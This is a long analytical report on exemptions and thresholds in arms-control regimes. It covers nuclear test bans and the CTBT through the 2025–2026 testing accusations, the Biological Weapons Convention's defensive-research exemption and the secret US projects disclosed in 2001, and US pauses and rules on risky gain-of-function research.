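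The drawback of exempting underground tests was that testing became routine. Moving tests underground removed the fallout, which had been the most popular reason for opposing them. The next real limit, agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, was loose. It capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington later insisted on renegotiating the verification terms, so the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. It voted 98 to 0, after declaring that "effective and continuing" underground tests should go on.

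### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Governments wanted exemptions for civilian as well as military work. During the moratorium, Livermore had promoted nuclear explosives as a way to dig harbours, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reflected that hope. Countries without nuclear weapons promised in the treaty not to acquire nuclear explosives of any kind. In return, Article V promised them a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them at a low charge.

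India did not join the NPT. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Other governments could doubt India's description but could not disprove it by measurement, because a nuclear device for digging a harbour works the same way as a bomb.

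The two superpowers faced a similar problem once they had capped weapon tests at 150 kilotons, because either could have fired a larger weapon and claimed it was for civil engineering. In 1976 their negotiators applied the same ceiling to peaceful explosions in a separate treaty, which the Senate also approved in 1990. Calling an explosion peaceful no longer allowed a larger one, so neither side had to judge the other's purpose.

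China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to defend the civilian exemption. In the mid-1990s it wanted to keep a right to peaceful explosions under a comprehensive ban, but Cochran and Paine found that this had almost no support among the other negotiators. The 1996 treaty bars both military and civilian nuclear explosions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

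### From 100 pounds to zero

In the late 1970s, President Carter's officials tried to negotiate a full ban and faced the question of how small an explosion must be before it stops counting as a test. Eisenhower had settled that question in secret for the hydronuclear experiments of 1960. Carter's officials debated a limit equivalent to 100 pounds of high explosive, a hundred times the old Los Alamos limit. The talks ended without a treaty.

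The Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing before diplomats had reached an agreement. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, and the United States conducted its last, a Los Alamos test called Divider, on 23 September 1992. Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American testing for nine months, and President Clinton extended the halt. "Most of us thought the moratorium would last a year," Brunish recalled. One planned test stayed on the Los Alamos schedule for years.

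When negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva, the five recognised nuclear powers held parallel talks about "activities not prohibited", meaning explosions too small for the ban to cover. By Cochran and Paine's account in April 1995, they were very far apart:

| Who | Largest explosion they wanted to keep | What it would be good for |
|---|---|---|
| United States, official position | 4 pounds | Safety checks and measurements on nuclear metals |
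| Britain | About 100 pounds | The same work, with fewer shots and more room for error |
| Russia | Tens of tons | Lighter fission weapons |
| France | 100 to 200 tons | Partial trials of "boosted" weapons, which use some fusion fuel |
| Some American defence and State Department officials | 300 tons | More freedom to modify warheads |

The largest figure is about 165,000 times the smallest, and both came from Washington. China would reportedly accept a true ban, but if the others kept a threshold, it wanted one high enough to allow substantial explosions, because it thought it was less able than they were to learn from tiny ones. Any compromise was therefore likely to raise the threshold. A four-pound limit would have suited the American laboratories but done little for China, and a limit high enough to satisfy China would hardly have banned testing.

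Cochran and Paine, who were campaigning for a zero-yield ban, argued that very small tests added little to the safety or reliability of existing weapons. They also warned that a country could use such tests to prepare new warhead designs that would be ready for full testing as soon as the treaty collapsed.

In August 1995 President Clinton backed a ban on all nuclear test explosions, however small. He attached six safeguards, which Senator Joseph Biden later told the Senate had been critical to the decision. The first was a stockpile stewardship programme to maintain nuclear weapons through inspection, computer simulation and experiments short of a nuclear explosion. The others covered modern laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, research on monitoring, intelligence on foreign programmes, and the option to withdraw from the treaty.

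The Clinton administration first wanted a clause that would let a country leave the treaty easily after ten years. Pentagon officials feared that a future president might hesitate to call a faulty warhead a threat to "supreme national interests", the usual ground for withdrawal. The administration gave up the ten-year clause in January 1995. Under the sixth safeguard, the president would instead be prepared to use the supreme-interests clause if the government could no longer vouch for a type of warhead critical to its deterrent. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the supreme-interests clause was an escape clause with a high penalty, because a president who used it would have to leave the treaty openly and other countries would probably start testing too.

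Stewardship gave the laboratories a well-funded replacement for testing, and much of their weapons work continued in another form. Congress appropriated 68.9 billion dollars for it from 1996 to 2008, slightly more than administrations requested. The money paid for the world's largest laser, a series of the world's fastest computers, and a machine that takes X-ray pictures of mock bomb cores as they implode.

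But the loss of full tests did constrain designers. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group overseeing the refurbishment of the W76, the most numerous American warhead, said his team had kept the nuclear part as close as possible to the 1978 original because small differences might have major effects. Where the engineers did not fully understand how their predecessors had made a material, they copied the old process as exactly as they could. In the 1960s, designers could have changed a warhead and test-fired it in Nevada to see whether it worked.

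### The Senate's refusal

The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the Senate voted on it in 1999. The Joint Chiefs again supported ratification "with the safeguards package", in the words of their chairman, General Henry Shelton. The Senate wrote the safeguards into the resolution by unanimous consent, and Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problem with them. The Senate then rejected the treaty, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present".

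In 1963 and 1990 the Senate approved limits on testing by huge margins, with assurances that underground tests would continue. In 1999 it rejected a treaty that would have ended them. Partisanship explains that defeat at least as well as the lack of an exemption for real explosions. Every Democrat supported the treaty except one who voted "present", and all but four Republicans opposed it, whereas Kennedy had worked hard to win Republicans over in 1963. Opponents also doubted that anyone could detect small foreign tests, or that the United States could be sure of its weapons without testing them, and Clinton could not have resolved either doubt by offering the laboratories more money.

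The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The treaty has still coincided with much deeper restraint than the 1963 treaty did. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has acknowledged a test since 1996. The treaty does not account for all of this restraint, since Moscow and Washington had stopped testing before anyone signed it.

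### What zero still allows

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers agree that the term means any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with high explosive, but the few fissions that occur die out without setting off such a reaction. These experiments are legal, and in 2021 Brunish described the American programme at the Nevada site as "very active".

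So zero yield is still a threshold carve-out, but the threshold is the point at which a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, instead of a yield in pounds. This means nobody has to bargain over a number. The rule would prohibit any of the 1960 hydronuclear experiments in which the reaction became self-sustaining, however little energy it released.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell permitted experiments from banned ones. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, but it can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. A tunnel experiment that releases the energy of a few pounds of TNT looks much like a subcritical one from a distance. The treaty allows inspectors to visit suspicious sites only once it is in force. In 2009 a commission appointed by Congress was still urging the five powers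 to agree on "a clear and precise definition" of what they could and could not do.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

American officials have for some years accused Russia of crossing that line with supercritical experiments, in which the chain reaction sustains itself. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in October 2023. Its officials pointed out that the United States had never ratified it and said Russia would test if the United States tested, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) explain in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*.

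On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought he was talking about missiles.

Three months later, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the president had meant Russian and Chinese tests that release nuclear energy (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also made the new accusation that China had carried out such a test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its work by "decoupling", which means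 setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small tremors that day, twelve seconds apart and far too weak for analysts to identify their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, the old Chinese test site. The signal had some features of an explosion, but an earthquake can produce the same features, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. American officials placed the event at the test site, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) put the two tremors more than 100 kilometres away. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests.

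Decoupling, or muffling an explosion in a cavity, is possible but difficult. An American scientific panel concluded in 2012 that a cavity in rock might reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton blast would look like one of 8 to 15 tons, well below what the network can identify with confidence. However, comparison with records of past tests can reveal much smaller explosions at a known site.

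If the charge is true, the size of the test matters. Explosions of a few hundred tons could help China develop improved weapon designs, which would be a serious breach. A test just above the limit would mainly help with safety work, corrections to computer models and some simple fission designs. It would be closer to what Los Alamos did in 1960.

The United States has less to gain from new tests than its rivals because it already has the records of 1,054 old ones. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow if it resumed full tests, and would use the chance to catch up. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options. On 9 October he said that nobody had independently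 confirmed the charges against Russia and China. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American government experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help analysts recognise a muffled test.

Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. Subcritical experiments would stay legal, but the United States, Russia and China would observe one another's with radiation detectors to confirm that none produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. All three governments would have to admit foreign instruments to their weapons sites, and Khrushchev's objection to inspectors would apply more strongly to those sites than it did to earthquake zones in 1963.

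## How much military work does the ban on biological weapons allow?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the weapons themselves. But it lets members keep the germs that could be used in such weapons, in any amount that a protective or peaceful purpose can justify, and it sets no numerical limit.

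Article I has two parts. In the first, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as a vaccine does.) The second part bans weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed to use" germs or toxins in war or for another hostile purpose, and it has no exemption for protective work.

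### Research and intent

Article I does not mention research. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden weapons, and an earlier British paper wanted suspicious research to be open to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left the word out, according to Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. So the two governments whose membership mattered most got a looser rule than Britain had proposed. Leitenberg does not report that either would have refused the stricter rule, so this is only moderate evidence that the exemption made the treaty possible.

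The United States had already decided how much military work on germs it wanted to keep. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed. A memorandum issued that month by Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, limited the remaining programme to defence but allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it.

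It is hard to say where defensive research should stop. A scientist who wants to protect soldiers from anthrax has to learn how it infects people and what might defeat a vaccine, and a weapons designer needs the same knowledge. In 1970 Leitenberg looked for features that separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that separating them was perhaps possible, but that an observer's judgment of one experiment depended largely on what the observer already suspected about the country's whole programme, which he admitted was circular. When the lawyer Richard Falk complained in 1984 that a distinction based only on intent invited abuse, a Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

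The treaty gives nobody the job of judging intent. It has no inspectors. The later chemical weapons treaty sets quantity limits on some protective work and lets inspectors check it. A member who suspects another can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, an option that Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* calls a political non-starter. Since 1987, members have also been supposed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Only 70 of the 139 members submitted any between 1987 and 1995, and just 11 did so every year.

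### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that the research had mimicked the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal.

| Project | Agency | What it involved | What officials wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
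| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | A contractor built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, filled with harmless substitutes | How well the bomb spread its contents |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | A team built a small production plant in Nevada from commercial parts and made harmless substitutes for anthrax | Whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and what signs might give them away |
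| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency, also part of the Pentagon | Scientists planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian researchers had described | Whether the American vaccine would work against it |

Each project responded to a particular threat. The CIA feared that the Soviet bomb was for sale and tried to buy one before making its own. The Pentagon had asked Russia for a sample of the new anthrax and had not received it. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke as saying that nobody had yet produced the strain and that work would wait for legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Some later accounts describe the strain as if it already existed.

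Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* is the most careful legal analysis of the three projects. He warns that nearly everything public about them comes from the same three reporters. Based on their evidence, he thinks Clear Vision was the most likely of the three to have broken the ban. Government lawyers had approved it, reasoning that nobody intended to use the bombs for attack, and CIA officials added that the bombs had no fuses and so were not working weapons. Other officials objected at the time that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb".

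The text supports the objectors. The protective exemption covers germs and toxins, but the ban on delivery devices concerns what an object is "designed" to do. Enemark gives the example of a man who uses a rifle to stir paint. His purpose is peaceful, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, said the treaty was never meant to legitimise delivery devices for defence, since a country could then build every component of a weapon and call the work defensive. The missing fuse is a better argument than the lawyers' appeal to intent because it at least concerns the object, but the tests were meant to find out how a real bomb would perform.

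The American law that implements the treaty may have encouraged the lawyers. It bans delivery systems "for use as a weapon", then defines that phrase to exclude anything held for protective or peaceful purposes. Congress thus extended the exemption to bombs, which the treaty's own exemption does not cover.

Bacchus and Jefferson are easier to defend. Enemark calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable", because the plant needed only a dangerous microbe to make weapons material. That seems a little strained, since the team had used ordinary commercial equipment and the same could be said of many vaccine plants. He finds Jefferson closest to permissible because the strain was a known threat, the planned quantity was very small, and the purpose, testing a vaccine, was clearly protective. But he still questions whether any amount of an anthrax strain that defeats vaccines can have a peaceful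 purpose.

Officials had interpreted the ban much more strictly twelve years earlier. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's main biodefence laboratory, told the Senate that the treaty clearly prohibited work on the stability, dissemination and delivery of germ weapons. The Pentagon said the same year that its programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and that all its work was unclassified. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) dates the change to the 1990s and suggests that the Gulf War, the revelations of Soviet defectors and the attempted germ attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, may have prompted it. The exemption grew in those years without any amendment to the treaty, because the officials who relied on the exemption also interpreted it.

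### Why Washington rejected inspections

The New York Times story appeared six weeks after the United States ended the only serious attempt to add inspections to the treaty. Members had been negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, since the mid-1990s. The chairman's draft of April 2001 required governments to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites most easily turned to making weapons. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites and could investigate any suspected site, declared or not, at short notice.

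The new Bush administration reviewed the draft protocol and found 37 serious problems. On 25 July its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reported that Washington would look for alternatives that posed no risk to its own preparations against germ warfare. In September, Clarke said the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense".

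Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the government was protecting its secrets. By her account, Mahley admitted to a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection that several agencies did biological work whose purpose might look ambiguous, and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures in order to protect that work. None of the three projects had appeared in the annual American reports under the treaty. Clarke answered "Absolutely not" when a journalist asked whether the secrecy of the projects had anything to do with the rejection.

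That denial is hard to reconcile with her own complaint about biodefence. The agencies' resistance probably mattered, but it was not the only reason for the decision. Drug companies feared for their trade secrets. Officials also had reason to doubt that inspectors would find a small germ plant, since they had just watched a team build one from shop-bought parts. Some other governments were also holding out for changes, so the talks might have failed even without American opposition. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, still called the decision a huge mistake, and most delegations had been willing to keep negotiating from the chairman's text.

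Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can expose a country's weaknesses. This applies to biodefence too, because a list of the germs an army cannot yet treat would help anyone planning an attack. To limit this risk, Rosenberg proposed that governments declare the existence and location of biodefence projects, admit inspectors, and keep only the sensitive results secret. That would have worked better for a vaccine test than for Clear Vision, whose existence was the embarrassing part.

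### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a far larger scale. In 1973, shortly after signing, it established Biopreparat, a military-funded organisation that developed new biological weapons under the cover of a state pharmaceutical enterprise developing vaccines. The foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) dates the violation from ratification in 1975 and describes its growth into the largest covert biological weapons programme the world had seen. Other countries discovered it only between 1989 and 1992, despite a large clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed roughly a hundred civilians.

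The defensive exemption did little to help Biopreparat hide its weapons work. Biopreparat's cover story was civilian medicine, and any treaty on biological weapons has to allow vaccine factories. If the negotiators had struck out the word "protective" and exempted only civilian work, it could have used the same cover.

The lack of inspectors mattered more. An enormous programme leaves traces, such as vaccine stocks beyond any peacetime need or large fermenters in secret plants. Both appear on a list of warning signs that Russia's foreign intelligence service published in 1993, and Leitenberg notes that the Soviet programme would always have matched the list. An American military list from the same year compares 40 features of weapons plants and legitimate ones, including waste treatment and air pressure, and Leitenberg thinks it distinguishes the two reasonably well. UN inspectors confirmed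 in 1995 that Iraq, which had run a secret programme since 1974, had made and stockpiled germ weapons. But they needed several years to do so, even with much stronger powers than the 2001 protocol would have granted.

Secrecy about defence may also have helped the Soviet programme less directly. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who defected, wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. In fact about 2,200 American researchers and technicians had lost their jobs. Alibek had spent years making banned weapons, so he had an obvious reason to say he thought the other side was doing it too. But the treaty gave Moscow no way to check, and the American right to study offensive aspects of germs made it easier to stay suspicious.

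### Should defenders build the threat?

Officials use the term "threat assessment" for research like the three American projects, in which scientists explore how an enemy might use a germ so that others can prepare for it. The argument for such research is strongest when the threat is specific. If a rival has published a way to get around a vaccine, a government that does not test its own vaccine may find out during an attack that the vaccine does not work. Enemark, though a critic, accepts that the research may be worth the risk in a case like that, and asks whether policymakers could in good conscience do less than they can to prepare.

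The argument is weaker when scientists invent the threat themselves. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on biological weapons whom Enemark cites, warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would approach a technical problem as the analyst would. So many modified germs are possible that guessing the right one would take extraordinarily good intelligence. Defence planners could keep imagining new dangers forever, in what Enemark calls an arms race with oneself. Tucker also feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the germ or the knowledge leaks to the enemies the scientists had imagined. He wanted the American president to renounce creating more dangerous germs for threat assessment and to urge other countries to do the same.

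Critics prefer defences that work against many germs at once, such as broad-acting drugs, quick diagnosis and good public health services. Rosenberg also doubted that the Clear Vision bomb tests had any defensive value, since planners ought to assume the worst about an enemy's bomb anyway. That argument seems right for most of what planners could have learned from Clear Vision. It is weaker against Jefferson, because assuming the worst cannot show whether an existing vaccine needs replacing.

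Leitenberg objects on grounds of consistency, asking what evidence the United States could use to call another country's programme offensive if it may itself study offensive uses, build a single munition and produce small amounts of agent. In 2002 an American official accused Cuba of "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort" and offered no proof. In 2005 the State Department cited published Chinese studies of airborne germs as one of its reasons for suspicion. Yet in 2004 a deputy director of a new American biodefence centre had listed its tasks, from acquiring and growing agents to packaging and dispersing them. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country doing such work, and that the disclosures would help others pass off their own projects as biodefence.

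The public record shows little sign of the predicted imitation. Leitenberg reports that official American estimates of how many countries had offensive programmes peaked at 13 in mid-2001, then fell by between a quarter and a third. Analysts may have grown more careful, and the estimates could miss secret programmes, but they do not show a rush to follow the American example. Foreign governments barely protested in 2001, partly out of sympathy after the attacks of 11 September. Leonard thought arguable, marginal violations rarely become big issues unless some government wants to use them for other reasons.

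The exempt work still grew enormously after somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. Federal spending on biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 budget year to $7.6 billion in 2005. Most of the money went to plainly defensive measures such as detectors, hospital equipment and training. Fear of another attack drove the growth, so it is not evidence of displacement. Rosenberg argued that the spores had almost certainly come from someone inside the biodefence establishment, which carries out the exempt work, and the FBI later reached the same conclusion.

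Rosenberg did find one document that explicitly recommends displacement, a report by American and British defence officials who met in London in November 2000 to discuss non-lethal weapons. The report asserted that treaties including the BWC did not apply to the US Departments of Justice and Energy. It advised the Pentagon to make an arrangement with one of those departments if it could not pursue a promising technology itself. The legal claim is wrong, since a treaty binds the whole country, and the report does not prove that anyone took the advice.

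### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the treaty's members put verification back on the agenda for the first time in two decades by creating the BWC Working Group, which decides by consensus. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". This second group would consider compulsory declarations, visits to sites and investigations of suspected violations. The draft also encouraged voluntary transparency exercises, but said they are no substitute for verification.

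President Trump surprised the delegates in September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The proposal had few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, describes an American side event that December at which officials listed many uses of AI, from drug development to screening DNA orders. DiNanno, speaking for the State Department, mentioned verification in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

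The working group missed its target of finishing in 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. Negotiators made more progress in August 2026, and by the end of that session they had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The same paper reports that the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding" and that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as one of the hardest remaining disputes.

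On the last day, the Dutch facilitator won agreement on what the verification group should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, the compromise follows Article I, starting with prohibited activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", then equipment and means of delivery. Quantities are a promising subject because an inspector can weigh a stock of anthrax without knowing why somebody grew it. But the October 2025 draft said that verification must not prejudice members' national security and that investigations must protect sensitive security information, much the same demands that Mahley made in 2001.

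The working group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, its proposals go to a review conference in 2027. Under the 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032.

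## Who was exempt from the pauses and rules on risky biological research?

Scientists have twice voluntarily halted risky biological experiments, in 1974 and 2012, and the US government has twice stopped paying for some, in 2014 and 2025. The 1974 halt concerned recombinant DNA, which is made in a laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. The technique had become much easier in 1973, and biologists worried that somebody might put genes from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Eleven American researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking "scientists throughout the world" to defer certain experiments until the dangers were better understood. They did not distinguish between civilian and military laboratories. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone observed the moratorium, though many scientists were unhappy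 about it.

### Asilomar leaves out weapons

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the work could restart. David Baltimore, one of the five organisers, told the opening session that the meeting would not cover genetic engineering, which he thought too political and likely to confuse the technical discussion. He also excluded the use of gene-splicing in weapons, although he had worried about military uses of biology for years.

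Berg told Grace forty years later that germ warfare had seemed beyond the scientists' influence, so they kept to the immediate problem. Cobb (2025) gives a less flattering account in *Money and murder*, which the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) summarises. According to Cobb, the organisers feared that the subject would provoke an alarmed overreaction and justified leaving it out by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The two accounts are compatible, but the convention was a poor excuse because it had no inspectors and did not take effect until a month after the meeting.

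The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar, and they hid their links to its weapons programme. In return for far more laboratory funding, Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop germ weapons using the same techniques discussed at the meeting. A session on weapons might have exposed the three scientists to awkward questions, but it would hardly have stopped the weapons work, since the Soviet government was prepared to violate a treaty.

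No government is known to have asked the organisers to leave weapons out, so the omission is not evidence that armed forces would have blocked the recommendations if weapons had been included. Leaving weapons out may have made it easier for the scientists to agree in the only four days they had.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines that anyone who took its money had to follow. Companies could choose whether to comply, and Baltimore recalled that all of them did. A laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its NIH grant, but this mattered little to an army laboratory with its own budget. The guidelines therefore applied to military work, classified or not, only to the extent that the Pentagon chose to adopt them or hired laboratories that also depended on NIH.

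The rules grew looser as researchers gained experience and nothing serious went wrong. Within twenty years most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

### The 2012 policy and classified research

Scientists doing gain-of-function experiments on H5N1 bird flu voluntarily stopped for about a year in 2012 after a dispute over the work. During the same period, the White House required federal agencies to look for similar risks in all the research they funded.

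*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* listed 15 germs and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, and seven kinds of worrying result, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Agencies had to find every project that combined an item from each list, assess its risks and reduce them. This applied to research in their own laboratories as well as research they funded elsewhere, so it covered Pentagon research, but only if it was unclassified.

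When an agency could not reduce the risks enough, it could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, end the funding, or classify the research. The policy added that agencies could consider referring classified research to another department for funding, which in effect allowed risky work to move elsewhere in the government instead of stopping. The figures that agencies sent to the White House covered only unclassified projects, so a project that became classified would no longer be counted.

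Secrecy is a sensible precaution if the main danger is that a terrorist will copy the methods. However, it does not stop a virus escaping through a torn glove, and it reduces the number of people who could notice that a laboratory is careless. No project is publicly known to have moved to a defence agency in this way, but outsiders would probably not have heard if one had.

### The 2014 pause

In 2014 inspectors found undeclared pathogens in insecure federal laboratories, and workers may have been exposed to dangerous germs. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. A footnote allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national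 security".

That November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained the procedure in a set of answers to common questions. A researcher applied to the official in charge of the grant. Agency staff decided whether the pause covered the experiment and whether it might qualify for a waiver, and the head of the agency then decided in writing whether to grant one. No one was required to publish that decision. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the waiver was an escape clause with a low penalty.

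Work under federal contracts stopped at once. The pause was voluntary for work under existing grants, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out both new and continuation funding. A scientist who kept working would therefore run out of money when the next instalment was due.

Published counts of the affected projects vary because they come from different dates. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, counted at least 14 institutions among them. According to the November answers, the number of projects could change as NIH went through the details with the researchers. By the time NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the published figures were 21 projects affected and 10 of those later exempted, which leaves 11 still stopped.

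Nearly half the affected projects received waivers, and the known waivers were granted on public health grounds. The *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on this kind of research, record a conference call in which one member asked how NIH consulted national security officials about waivers. Dennis Dixon, an NIH official, replied that the only exceptions he knew of concerned public health, such as work on laboratory animals that could be used to test treatments for MERS and SARS.

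Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office added that other agencies might be looking at national security more closely. He said the pause might affect the 18 federally funded projects under NIH review, and he knew of no others. If that list was complete, no Pentagon project needed a waiver, but an official on a public call would not have mentioned a classified project.

Some agencies continued their own research without any waiver. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, decided that the pause did not cover the agency's in-house projects, which concerned vaccines and drug resistance. The Department of Agriculture said the pause did not cover its bird flu work either, because that work used poultry and the rule was about mammals. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted tighter controls, questioned whether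 the CDC had classified its projects correctly. The agency's representative assured him that it had stopped experiments like its earlier reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Both agencies may well have been right, but they were interpreting a rule that restricted their own scientists.

The strongest pressure for exemptions came from civilian researchers. The advisory board voted 20 to 1 for a statement that, among other things, urged the government to grant exceptions quickly. Mark Denison, who studied coronaviruses at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that nobody had a good animal model for MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. The minutes list a Pentagon representative as present but record no comment from the Pentagon.

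### The rules that followed

Officials had expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. White House guidance in 2017 recommended how agencies should review research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined that review with the one created in 2012. The 2024 policy also barred federal money for the riskiest research in seven countries, including China and Russia (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

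These rules worked mainly by attaching conditions to federal money, including Pentagon grants, so they could apply to a university laboratory working for the armed forces. Privately funded research was mostly outside federal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main exception was the handling of certain listed germs, which the government regulates regardless of who pays.

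The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, required agency heads to report any exception to the White House science office, which would review it with the national security adviser. The order did not limit the grounds for an exception. Agency heads therefore had more freedom than in 2014 to choose a reason, but they also had to justify it to the White House.

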